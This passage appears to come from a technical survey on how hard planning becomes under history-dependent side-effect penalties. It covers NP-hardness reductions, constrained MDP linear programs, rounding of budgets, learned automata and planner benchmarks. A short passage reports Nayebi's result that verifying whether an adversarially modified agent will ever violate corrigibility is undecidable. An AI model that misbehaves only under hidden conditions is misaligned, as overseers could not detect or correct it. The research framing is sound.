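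Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, study planning with a limit on the variance of the total reward, a measure of how much that total differs from run to run. Their proofs show two sources of hardness that side-effect penalties share, although variance is not itself a side effect.

In their first proof, the run ends immediately with probability 1/2 and a reward of zero. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states and chooses a reward of $r_i$ or $-r_i$ at the $i$-th. The variance can be zero only if the chosen rewards cancel exactly. The numbers 3, 5 and 8 can cancel, since $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$, but 3, 5 and 7 can't. Deciding whether a list of numbers can cancel this way is NP-complete. As with damage budgets, this proof needs large numbers.

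The second proof needs only rewards of 1 and −1, but it applies to agents that choose actions from the time and current state alone, without seeing the accumulated reward. The same proof works for a side effect with almost no changes. Suppose a robot starts in one of several corridors, chosen at random, each with three doors. Going through a door pushes a lever up or down and leads to a room where the robot can move the lever one notch up or down. The robot receives a penalty if the lever does not end in its original position. The state includes the robot's position but not the lever's.

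One bit of memory makes the problem trivial, because a robot that remembers which way it pushed the lever can always push it back. Without memory, the robot must make the same move in a given room whichever door it came through. To avoid the penalty in every run, it needs a compatible set of choices, with one move for each room and one door for each corridor. If the rooms represent variables, the corridors clauses, and the doors the three literals in each clause, this is 3SAT. Finding the best policy that ignores history can therefore be NP-hard even when finding the best policy with memory is easy. A designer who drops the memory to save computation, but still wants the best policy under the true penalty, may have a harder problem to solve.

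Piribauer (2024), in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, studies the opposite goal of maximizing variance. If the value depends only on the run's final state, an algorithm finds the maximum variance in polynomial time. If the value accumulates during the run, with rewards written in binary, the paper's algorithm takes exponential time. This is an upper bound and doesn't prove hardness, but the two cases resemble damage visible in the final state and damage that has to be added up during the run.

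### Undecidable questions

All the problems so far are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer eventually. With a finite augmented model and full observation, a planner could in principle evaluate every stationary policy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves an undecidability result in a setting that includes an impact penalty. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's framework gives the agent five utility functions in strict order of priority. One of them rewards low impact through a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs.

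It is undecidable whether an agent that an adversary has modified will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve for all programs. A modified agent might run any program and misbehave only if the program stops, so predicting its behaviour would solve the halting problem. The theorem is about verifying such agents, not about planning with an impact penalty, and the difficulty comes from allowing arbitrary modifications. Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can certify safety over a limited number of steps in polynomial time.

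Planning can be undecidable when the agent cannot observe the outcomes of its actions and has no time limit. No algorithm can then determine in every case whether the agent can reach a goal with at least a given probability. This problem could arise when the robot never sees a harm, but not when it can record the harm in a finite memory.

### What worst-case proofs leave open

A hardness proof shows that any algorithm that is always correct must be slow on some inputs, but not that those inputs occur in practice. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) tell students not to be discouraged by worst-case results, because these may reveal very little about the average case or about problems in a specific domain. Bylander also accepts methods that solve most instances efficiently as valid, though he analyzes only methods that solve all instances.

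In a hard row of gates, the same objects recur at gates that are far apart, in a tangled pattern. If each object stands in one place and the robot passes it only at a few neighbouring gates, the robot can forget about the object soon afterwards, so the memory stays small however long the row is. The reduction does not show that planning is hard in buildings of this kind.

It also doesn't show that any single problem of a given size is hard. With 20 objects, a computer can check all 1,048,576 possible sets of broken objects in seconds. Even with thousands of objects, the search is short if the best route breaks only a few. A planner that branches only at gates where both objects are still whole, and abandons a branch after ten breakages, explores at most 1,024 complete branches.

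Even the hardness results for exponential and doubly exponential time, which definitely rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, only describe how running time grows with problem size. An algorithm could still be fast on every problem a designer will ever write down and become very slow only on larger ones.

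## Restrictions and approximations with guarantees

Planning with a history-dependent penalty stays tractable when a small memory is enough. When the penalty requires a large memory, the designer can accept a weaker limit on side effects or a plan that is provably close to the best one.

### A fixed number of bounded counters

If the memory consists of $k$ counters, each capped at $K$, it has $(K+1)^k$ possible values, and the augmented model has $N(K+1)^k$ states. For fixed $k$ this is polynomial in $N$ and $K$, so planning stays tractable as long as $K$ is not exponentially large. For example, counting splashes, scratches and minutes of noise, each up to 10, turns the 225 cells of the puddle grid into 299,475 states.

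The number of counters must not grow with the problem, as it does with a once-per-object penalty, which needs a counter for every object.

A counter for money can have a very large cap. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study agents whose total cost must stay within a budget at every step of every run. Their planner works forwards from the start to find the totals that the agent can reach without risking exceeding the budget, and the augmented model contains only those totals. Planning time is proportional to $D$, the largest number of different totals possible at any one step. If each cost takes at most $b$ bits to write and a run has $H$ steps, then $D \le H\,2^{b+1}$. For 40 steps and three-bit costs, $D$ is at most 640.

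McMahan and Zhu point out that their method runs in polynomial time on any real machine, because computers store numbers with a fixed precision. This is not much help, since with 32-bit costs the same bound allows about 344 billion totals. They acknowledge that the method can require too much computation when the precision is high.

### Limits on the average

Sometimes the designer cares only about the average over many runs, such as the mean damage per trip. A constrained MDP caps the expected sum of per-step costs $c(s,a)$ at $B$, and the planner needs no memory to satisfy this limit.

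Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers make up the policy's occupancy measure. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the planner solves this linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'\\
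& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le B,\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint balances the visits: the agent can only act in $s'$ as often as it starts there or arrives there. The second is the cap. From a solution, the planner reads off the probability of each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

For the puddle grid with eight actions, the program has 1,800 variables and 226 constraints besides the non-negativity conditions.

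To see why memory can't improve the result, take any policy $\sigma$, however much history it uses, and let $x$ be its occupancy measure. It satisfies the balance equations, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Now compute $\pi$ from $x$ with the formula above. The visits $y(s)$ under $\pi$ satisfy

$$y(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s} y(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

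and so do the visits under $\sigma$. These equations have only one solution. If there were two, their difference $z$ would satisfy $\sum_s |z(s)| \le \gamma \sum_s |z(s)|$, and since $\gamma < 1$, $z$ must be zero. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, the same expected reward and the same expected cost. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives this result for much more general state spaces. Mutti and colleagues give the version for runs with a time limit, where $\pi$ may also depend on the time.

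The agent may, however, have to choose at random. Suppose the car's only route leads through four puddles, each fast crossing costs 1 and each slow one 2, and the mean number of fast crossings may not exceed 1.5. A car that always makes the same choices makes a whole number of fast crossings, so it can make at most one. If it also tosses a coin to choose its speed at a second puddle, it averages 1.5 and uses the whole allowance. With a single cap, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, because a linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the constraints that keep variables non-negative.

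A fixed-weight penalty doesn't achieve the same thing. The car drives fast through all four puddles if the penalty per fast crossing is below 1, and slowly through all four if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the car has no preference, so the penalty doesn't hold it to a mean of 1.5.

The program covers any side effect whose total is a sum over single steps, such as splashes or money. It can't limit the mean number of *different* objects broken, because that number is not such a sum.

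### Average limits and limits on each run

A cap on the mean allows very different runs. The table compares three ways of crossing the four puddles, each with a mean of two fast crossings.

| Policy | Mean cost | Runs with more than two fast crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at the start, then drive fast at all four or at none | 6 | 50% |
| Toss a coin at each puddle | 6 | 31.25% |
| Drive fast at the first two and slowly at the others | 6 | 0% |

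The first policy breaks a limit of two crossings in half its runs, although its mean is exactly two. It has the same occupancy measure as the second policy, since both cross each puddle fast half the time. The occupancy measure therefore doesn't determine how often a run exceeds the limit, and a program that contains only the occupancy measure can't enforce such a limit.

A cap on the mean can still give a guarantee for single runs. By Markov's inequality, the chance of three or more fast crossings is at most a third of the mean number, so capping the mean at 0.15 keeps that chance to at most 5%. This needs no memory, but it makes the car drive slowly almost everywhere, for a mean cost of 7.85. A car that counts its fast crossings can drive fast through two puddles in 95% of runs and through all four in the other 5%, for a mean cost of 5.9. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from tightening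 the budget in this way can be arbitrarily large, and that policies computed for mean or probability limits can exceed a strict per-run budget by any amount.

To directly limit the chance of more than two fast crossings, the designer adds the number of fast crossings, capped at 3, to the state and assigns a cost of 1 when it goes from two to three. Each run incurs this cost at most once, so the expected cost equals the probability of exceeding the limit. The problem is then a constrained MDP with 900 states, which the same linear program solves. Srivastava and colleagues use a program of this kind with a learned memory. For runs that never end, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also enlarges the state to turn a problem with a limit on the chance of a violation into a constrained MDP.

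If the budget must hold in every run, random choices no longer help. Whenever a policy randomises, every action it might take must already be safe, so the agent can take the best one. McMahan and Zhu use this argument to show that a deterministic policy is sufficient, provided it sees the running total.

### Discounting and the length of the history

With a discount factor below 1, events far in the future hardly affect the value, so a planner can ignore everything after some step $n$. If the reward at each step, with any penalty included, is at most 1 in size, the steps from $n$ onwards contribute at most

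$$\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

This is below 0.1 when

$$n > \frac{\ln\big(0.1\,(1-\gamma)\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the right-hand side is about 687.3, so 688 steps are enough. The planner needs 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,206 for $\gamma = 0.999$. Dropping the later steps changes any policy's value by less than 0.1, so the best policy for the shortened problem is within 0.2 of the true optimum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that their finite-horizon algorithms extend to discounted problems for the same reason.

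The cut-off makes some infinite memories finite. For example, for the 25% rule on routes of any length, the running total $4f-t$ can take at most 2,753 values within 688 steps.

It doesn't make arbitrary histories manageable, because even with only two actions there are $2^{688}$ action sequences of this length, a number with 208 digits. It also doesn't help with the 20 breakable objects, because a robot has plenty of time to reach all of them in 688 steps.

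Sampling possible futures from the current state lets a planner avoid listing the states, but the same exponential growth remains. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) cites a lower bound by Kearns and colleagues on the number of samples such a planner needs. The bound is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, but the exponent grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, halving $\varepsilon$ lengthens the horizon by 69 steps, and each added step doubles the size of a search tree with two branches per step.

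Discounting also makes later harms count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 applied after 230 steps counts about as much as a penalty of 1 now. This may be acceptable for noise that annoys people at the time, but it is a poor fit for a slow leak, because the agent has little reason to prevent damage that appears late.

### Rounded totals

For damage in money, the planner can keep a coarser total. Suppose it rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\ell$ before adding it. After $H$ steps, the rounded total is never above the true one and falls short of it by at most $H\ell$. McMahan and Zhu derive two guarantees from this:

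- Every policy that respects the true budget also respects it in rounded costs. The best policy for the rounded model therefore earns at least as much as the best policy for the original problem.
- Its rounded total never exceeds $B$, so its true total never exceeds $B + H\ell$.

With a budget of €10,000 and a run of 40 steps, the puddle grid has about 225 million augmented states if the planner counts damage in cents. Counting in units of €25 reduces that to 90,225, and the damage can exceed the budget by at most €1,000.

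A designer who can't accept any overshoot can plan with a budget of €9,000 instead. The agent then stays within the true limit but may lose much more than 10% of the reward. If the only route to the goal causes €9,500 of damage in a single step, the planner rejects it and the agent never reaches the goal.

McMahan and Zhu tested the method on random problems with one state and two actions, in which the agent chooses at every step whether to accept a reward that carries a cost. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded version, which was allowed to overshoot by 10%, took 2 seconds for 100 steps. Because these problems have only one state, the times show how much work the running total adds, not how the method performs in a large world.

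The saving shrinks when there are several budgets, because the planner must track every combination of their rounded totals. Three budgets with 401 values each have about 64 million combinations. Large individual costs can also be a problem if costs can be negative, but not if damage only accumulates, because any single cost above the budget would then permanently exceed it.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, extends rounding to policies that make no random choices. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem hard under a cap on the mean, because choosing whole actions within a budget is like packing a knapsack. McMahan's algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies for mean limits as well as per-run limits, in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

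Rounding also works for the variance of the damage, though less well. Let $W$ be the total damage in a run. If the state includes the running total, $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ are linear functions of the occupancy measure, although the variance is not. A linear program can therefore find the smallest possible variance for a given mean. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that for integer rewards of size at most $K$, this takes pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in $K$ but not in the number of digits of $K$. They approximate the trade-off between mean and variance by dividing the range of possible means into narrow intervals and solving one program for each. They leave open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can compute the exact trade-off.

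If the planner rounds to multiples of $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the mean changes by at most $T\delta$, but the mean of the square can change by up to $2KT^2\delta$, where $K$ is the maximum damage per step. With $K = 10$, 40 steps and rounding to 0.01, the error is at most 0.4 in the mean but can reach 320 in the mean of the square. A designer who cares about the variance therefore needs much finer rounding than one who cares about the total.

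All these guarantees assume that a planner can treat similar totals similarly. A penalty on every second splash breaks that assumption, because the penalty depends on whether the number of splashes is odd or even, and rounding down to an even number removes that information.

### Merged memories and recent windows

More generally, a planner can replace a large memory with any smaller one and accept some error in the penalties. Let $\hat m(h)$ be the value of the smaller memory after the history $h$, updated by a fixed rule of its own, and let $\hat c$ be the penalty that the planner uses in place of the true penalty $C$. Suppose that

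$$\big|\hat c(s,\hat m(h),a) - C(h,a)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every history $h$ that ends in a state $s$ and every action $a$. The best policy for the smaller model then loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy of any kind.

Both models have the same transition dynamics, so a given policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in each. Each penalty is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy's value is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The chosen policy's value may be overestimated, and the truly best policy's value underestimated, each by up to that amount.

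The bound is useful for penalties that fade. Suppose a noisy step by a cleaning robot adds a penalty of 1/2 at the next step, 1/4 at the one after that, and so on, because people gradually stop being annoyed. An exact memory would have to cover every step since the start of the run. A memory of the last ten steps has 1,024 possible values and omits at most 1/1024 from each step's penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.2, while the penalties for constant noise would add up to nearly 100.

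For the third-splash penalty, merging can make the bound useless. If the planner merges histories with one and two earlier fast crossings, it must assign the same penalty to the next fast crossing in both, although the true penalties are 0 and 10. The best compromise is 5, so $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the bound allows a loss of up to 1,000.

A window of recent steps fails completely if the important event happened before it. The standard example is the T-maze, where a signal at the start of a corridor shows the agent whether the goal is above or below the junction at the far end. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) use the T-maze as a test problem in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* and note that no model that looks back a fixed number of steps can represent it.

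A side-effect version works the same way. Suppose a robot sees at the start which of two rooms has a sleeping child in it, then goes down a corridor of 30 cells and has to enter one of the rooms. Waking the child carries a penalty of 10, and either room is equally likely to be the child's. If the robot remembers only the last ten steps, it has lost the signal by the time it reaches the rooms and can only guess, so its expected penalty is 5. This happens even though a ten-step window has over a million possible move sequences when the robot has four moves. Adding one bit that records the signal reduces the expected penalty to zero.

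### Learning the memory from data

If nobody knows the rule behind a penalty, an agent may be able to learn from experience what it needs to remember. Brafman and De Giacomo introduced a suitable model, the regular decision process, in 2019. The next state and the reward may depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton. The agent sees the events and the rewards, but not the automaton.

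*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The agent acts at random for many runs, and the algorithm builds an automaton from the recorded runs. It treats two histories as the same state unless the data show that different futures follow them. The automaton gives an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve.

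How much data the algorithm needs depends on the number of automaton states and on three properties of the process:

- *Reachability* $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which random actions reach an automaton state within a set number of steps.
- *Distinguishability* $\mu$ measures how different the futures of two automaton states look under random actions. For any two states, the probability of some sequence of events must differ by at least $\mu$.
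- The *degree of determinism* $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any next state.

With $n$ as a known upper bound on the number of automaton states, $A$ actions, rewards of at most $R$ and $|\Sigma|$ different combinations of action, next state and reward, the expected number of actions is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{A\,n\,|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2}+\frac{n^2|\Sigma|^2A^2R^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

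where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted loss. This is polynomial, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ alone is $10^{14}$. One reason is that the proof needs a very accurate model. For these values and $R=1$, the learned transition probabilities may differ from the true ones by only about 3 parts in 100 million. The formula is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

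The agent needs less data if the designer already knows what it must remember. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learning an ordinary MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run. McMahan and Zhu's bound for a known running total multiplies this rate by $D$, the number of possible totals. For the puddle count, $D$ would be at most 4.

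The learning method suits the puddle penalty if random driving often leads to a third fast crossing. It does not suit a penalty that applies only after 20 particular actions in a row, because choosing randomly between two actions produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. This is so even though a memory of 21 values is enough for the penalty. Ronca and De Giacomo prove that the bound needs all of their parameters, assuming that a standard learning problem in cryptography is hard.

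Random exploration is also a strange way to learn about side effects, because the agent has to cause them. Later work uses recorded data instead. In 2023, Cipollone and colleagues gave the first such algorithm with a guarantee, but the amount of data it needs also depends on distinguishability, which can be extremely small. In the T-maze, for example, the observations along the corridor are the same for both signals, and any particular path from the middle back to the signal, or on to the goal, becomes exponentially less likely as the corridor gets longer.

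Deb and colleagues avoid this by comparing broader events, such as "the signal appears at some later point", whose probabilities are sums over many paths. In a T-maze with runs of five steps, their method learned an automaton of 18 states and a policy with an average reward of 4. FlexFringe, an established program for learning automata, produced 29 states and a policy that earned no reward. In the largest test, with runs of 15 steps, the average reward was 0.91 for the new method and 0.33 for FlexFringe, but the new method's automaton had 5,134 states. The new method found better policies in these tests, but its automaton was not always smaller.

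Some records can't reveal the memory. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study when data from a fixed policy can distinguish two candidate models. If both models give the same probability to everything that can happen under that policy, no number of runs can distinguish them. This can happen even if the policy visits every automaton state. In their version of the T-maze, an agent that always waits passes through the states that record each signal but never takes the action that would show the difference.

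Murjani and Patel give a procedure for comparing two candidate models. It searches the pairs of states the models can reach together for an action on which they disagree, and it took 4.65 seconds to check about a million pairs. If the recorded policy can't separate the models, the procedure can identify the experiment that would. In three of their four test environments, the distinguishability that Cipollone and colleagues' guarantee requires was zero, and adding the missing experiment restored it each time. The procedure needs two specific models, and Murjani and Patel leave open how to do this for a whole class of models.

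Suppose a careful driver never makes a third fast crossing. One model gives the third fast crossing a penalty of 10, and another gives it no penalty. Both fit the driver's records equally well, and only a third fast crossing can distinguish them. That crossing is itself the side effect, so an agent that must not cause it has to get the rule from someone who already knows it.

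## Planner benchmarks on enlarged models

Two studies measured how long a planner takes on ordinary problems with a history-dependent reward or penalty, which the hardness proofs do not establish. One used rewards written as temporal formulas, and the other examined side effects in classical planning.

### Four translations in one planner

Bacchus and colleagues published their translations in 1996 and 1997 without reporting an implementation. Thiébaux and colleagues, whose study appeared in 2006, built a planner called NMRDPP that runs these translations and one of their own. The user writes each rule as a formula with a number attached. The experiments use positive numbers, which are rewards, but a negative number turns the same formula into a penalty without changing the history that the state must include.

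- The simple translation (PLTLSIM in the study) lists the augmented states one by one and tracks every subformula of the rules.
- The minimising translation (PLTLMIN) also lists the states, but tracks only the subformulas that regression requires.
- The decision-diagram method (PLTLSTR) never lists the states. It adds a yes-or-no feature for each time-dependent part of the rule and passes the factored model to SPUDD, a planner that stores values in compact diagrams and so handles many states at once.
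- The progression method (FLTL) creates an augmented state only when the search reaches it.

In *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2013) designed the progression method for planners that search forward from the starting state. Such a planner keeps a partial policy and a set of edge states that it has reached but not yet explored. It estimates each edge state's value optimistically, explores those that the current best policy can reach, recalculates the values and repeats. Once the best policy leads to no unexplored state, it is optimal, because no alternative looked better even on an optimistic estimate. If time runs out earlier, the planner returns the best policy it has found.

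As its memory, the method keeps a future-tense formula and updates it at every step. For the puddle rule, let *splash* be true after a fast crossing and let *pay* mean that the penalty is due now. With $\mathsf{X}$ for "next" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", the formula is

$$\neg\mathit{splash}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{splash}\wedge\mathsf{X}(\neg\mathit{splash}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{splash}\wedge\mathsf{X}(\neg\mathit{splash}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{splash}\wedge\mathit{pay})))))$$

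The formula stays the same at each step without a splash. The first splash removes the outer layer and the second removes the next one. At the third, continuing without a penalty would make the formula false, so the planner applies the penalty. The formula then becomes "true" and nothing is left to track. These four formulas correspond to the counts 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more". The planner builds the states that follow a third splash only if the search explores a route with three splashes.

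### Results in artificial worlds

Thiébaux and colleagues first compared the methods in four small worlds with $n$ yes-or-no features and in randomly generated ones. In one of the four, each action switches one feature on or off but may fail. In another, a single action can lead to any of the $2^n$ states. The remaining two come from earlier tests of SPUDD and are its best and worst cases.

Making the random worlds less structured or less predictable slowed all the methods slightly but rarely changed which was fastest. Changing the rule had a much larger effect. The simple translation was often ten times slower than the minimising one, and the researchers left it out of most comparisons. The decision-diagram method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. It was slowest on rules that describe a long sequence of events, because it splits the formula into parts and must then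 recover their order. Progression, which takes the events one at a time, was fastest on these rules.

The minimising translation did not always produce the smallest model. Suppose the features are $n$ lamps, and the agent earns the same reward for each lamp that was on one step ago. If an action switches at most one lamp, the number of lit lamps changes by at most one per step, so three memory values per state are enough. The progression method produced a model at most three times the original size. The minimising translation also recorded which lamp had changed, so its model grew in proportion to $n$.

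Some history matters only under policies that a good planner would reject. To test this, the researchers rewarded reaching a goal $n$ steps after a trigger, then raised a competing reward for avoiding either the trigger or the goal. The progression method ran much faster once avoiding the trigger became the better choice, while the decision-diagram method sped up when avoiding the goal became better instead. The minimising translation did not speed up in either case, because it builds the memory for every possible policy in advance. For side effects, this favours progression if a good policy seldom causes the event the agent would have to remember, such as a spill that makes later footsteps harmful.

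These comparisons probably understate how well forward search can perform. The researchers used the crudest possible estimate for unexplored states, the sum of all rewards in the problem, so that its quality would not obscure the differences between translations.

### The elevator problem

Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012) tested only artificial worlds in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, an earlier version of the study. The full study adds an elevator problem from a planning competition. One action sends the elevator to a floor, where waiting passengers get in and those who have arrived get out. In the simple variant, the planner earns 50 the first time it delivers each passenger. The hard variant adds rewards of 2 for a non-stop journey, 5 for keeping a supervised passenger with a supervisor, and 10 for travelling in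 only one direction.

With $n$ floors and $n$ passengers, the original model has up to $n \cdot 3^n$ states, because each passenger is waiting, on board or delivered. The "delivered" feature already records the history that the simple variant needs. Even so, both listing translations produced larger models than progression, because they distinguished states by which passenger had just got out. The decision-diagram method was fastest on small problems but ran out of memory on larger ones, where progression was fastest. An estimate of 50 for each undelivered passenger, discounted by one step, made the search expand fewer states and eventually saved time too.

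Progression was again the fastest method in the hard variant. Its model was only slightly smaller than that of the minimising translation, and most of its advantage came from avoiding minimisation. Each point on the study's curves for the simple variant comes from a single random problem, so small differences between methods mean little.

All the methods could solve only very small instances of the hard variant. At the 2000 planning competition, the classical planner PROPPLAN solved a version with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much slower computer. That version has about 139 billion combinations of positions and passenger states. The comparison does not isolate how much history dependence slows planning, because the classical version treats the special services as strict requirements and tracks them through additional actions and preconditions, whereas NMRDPP had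 to weigh the services against each other with general methods for MDPs.

### Forbidden events

A strict ban can make the search smaller. NMRDPP accepts a formula that every good run should satisfy, updates it along with the reward formulas, and discards any action that makes it false. In a 2004 planning competition, the version given such formulas reached the goal in every run of six problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, while the version without them could not attempt any. None of the competition's rewards depended on history, so the result shows only how much pruning helps.

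Simple pruning detects a violation only when it happens. If a corridor's only exit crosses a rug that the robot must not dirty, the planner may explore the whole corridor first. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed planners that learn during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition. These planners also use simplified versions of the problem to recognise such states. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than simple pruning or compiling the ban into an ordinary planning problem. The condition must refer to a single state, so a ban on a third splash would still need a counter.

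### Side effects in symbolic planning

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, study problems in STRIPS, whose yes-or-no features are called fluents. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a fluent whose final value differs from its starting value although the goal did not ask for the change.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can no longer reach it afterwards.
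- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

The main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil into every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. The direct route cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and one plan that includes cleaning blocks only one goal. Under this plan, the raccoon has to take a detour to its fountain, so the plan has two policy side effects.

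All three definitions depend only on the final state, which includes where the oil is, so the planner does not need to track when the truck leaked it. Oil that the truck has cleaned up no longer counts. The search still becomes harder, because the planner has to compare ways of reaching the goal by the damage they leave.

Klassen and colleagues turn this comparison into an ordinary planning problem with action costs. For fluent side effects, the construction works as follows:

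1. The truck's usual actions cost nothing.
2. Once the goal is true, an extra action called *end* becomes available. After it, the truck can't act any more.
3. The planner must then check every fluent outside the goal. A check is free if the fluent has its starting value and costs 1 if it has changed.

The lowest-cost plan therefore has the fewest fluent side effects, but it may be longer than necessary because the usual actions have zero cost. Each check sets a flag to record that it has been done. If the planner could check 20 fluents in any order, the flags alone would have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Klassen and colleagues fix the order, which reduces this to 21.

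For policy side effects, the planner works backwards through each of the other agents' plans to find the conditions under which the plan's remaining steps still succeed. The check carries no penalty if one of these conditions holds. Goal side effects require the most work. The planner saves a copy of the final state, searches for a way to get another agent to its goal, restores the copy and moves on to the next goal. It therefore has to solve one problem for the truck and one for each goal on the list.

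### Measured overhead

Klassen and colleagues tested ten problems, including versions of standard competition domains about air travel, floor painting and storage. Ordinary planning took 0.4 or 0.5 seconds on each. Planning to avoid side effects took about 14 to 200 times as long, between 6.1 and 99.7 seconds, including the time to construct the new problem.

The goal-preserving method used a different planner because its construction contains conditional effects that the other methods' planner could not handle. Its times are therefore not directly comparable with theirs.

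The table lists the sizes and times from both studies. $F$ is the number of fluents in the original problem, and the times for side-effect planning include construction. "Curve only" means the study plots the result without giving numbers.

| Problem | Original size | Enlarged size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $n$ features true for the first time | $2^n$ states | constant multiple of $2^n$ | no figures; decision diagrams fastest |
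| $n$ features true in a fixed order from the start | $2^n$ states | about $n \cdot 2^n$ | no figures; progression fastest |
| Neighbouring features true in consecutive steps | $2^n$ states | polynomial multiple of $2^n$ | no figures; decision diagrams fastest |
| All $n$ features true $n$ steps ago | $2^n$ states | about $4^n$ | no figures; decision diagrams fastest up to $n=12$ |
| Elevator, both variants | up to $n \cdot 3^n$ states | curve only | curve only |
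| Truck and animals, goal side effects | $F$ fluents | about $2F$ | 0.5 s → 38.6 s |
| Floor painting, largest case, goal side effects | $F$ fluents | about $2F$ | 0.5 s → 99.7 s |
| Storage, third case, fluent side effects | $F$ fluents | about $2F$ | 0.4 s → 7.9 s |
| The same with two copies of each object added | $F$ fluents | about $2F$ | 0.4 s → 213.3 s |

The growth reported in the third row is larger than necessary. The current state already contains every feature, so the event can be detected at the next step, and one extra bit is enough to carry the resulting reward into the new state. Attaching the reward to the transition instead requires no extra memory.

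In the last row, the extra objects play no part in the task. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but constructing the fluent-preserving problem took 55 times as long as before, and solving it took 23 times as long. The program writes out every action for every combination of objects, so tripling the number of objects produces $3^4 = 81$ times as many versions of an action that involves four objects. This growth is polynomial, and Klassen and colleagues suggest that working with the general action descriptions, or writing out fewer combinations, could reduce it.

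The extra time reduced policy side effects from 40 to 11 across the ten problems. Goal side effects fell from six to one, with less room for improvement because only three of the ordinary plans had any. Minimising the number of changed fluents was less reliable. In one floor-painting problem, it introduced a goal side effect that the ordinary plan did not have, because counting changes gives every fluent equal weight.

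### Benchmarks beside the worst-case proofs

These measurements show how the methods performed on problems the researchers chose, and even a small change in the problem can reverse the methods' ranking. On the rule about what happened $n$ steps ago, the decision-diagram method was fastest up to $n=12$, but it ran out of memory on larger problems while the other methods kept working.

Neither study tested the row of gates from the hardness proof, although it fits the fluent compilation exactly. The robot's position changes by the same amount on every route, so the plan with the fewest fluent side effects breaks the fewest objects. Finding that plan is NP-hard, even if a planner solves storage or air travel problems quickly.

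The choice of domains also hides how hard it is to describe the problem. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that standard planning benchmarks assume the state description and goal are complete, so they are not designed to expose safety problems. The researchers wrote the oil fluents into the truck problem by hand. If the model had no fluent for oil, all three methods would treat the direct route as harmless, and their running times would not reveal the damage.

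## Gridworld experiments with and without a learned memory

If a model's designers overlook a side effect, the agent has to learn about it after deployment, usually from someone who watches it work. Researchers have tested two ways of learning side effects on small grids. In one, the agent has no memory and learns a penalty for each state and action. In the other, it fits a small memory to labelled runs and plans with a model that includes that memory.

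### The task first, the penalty second

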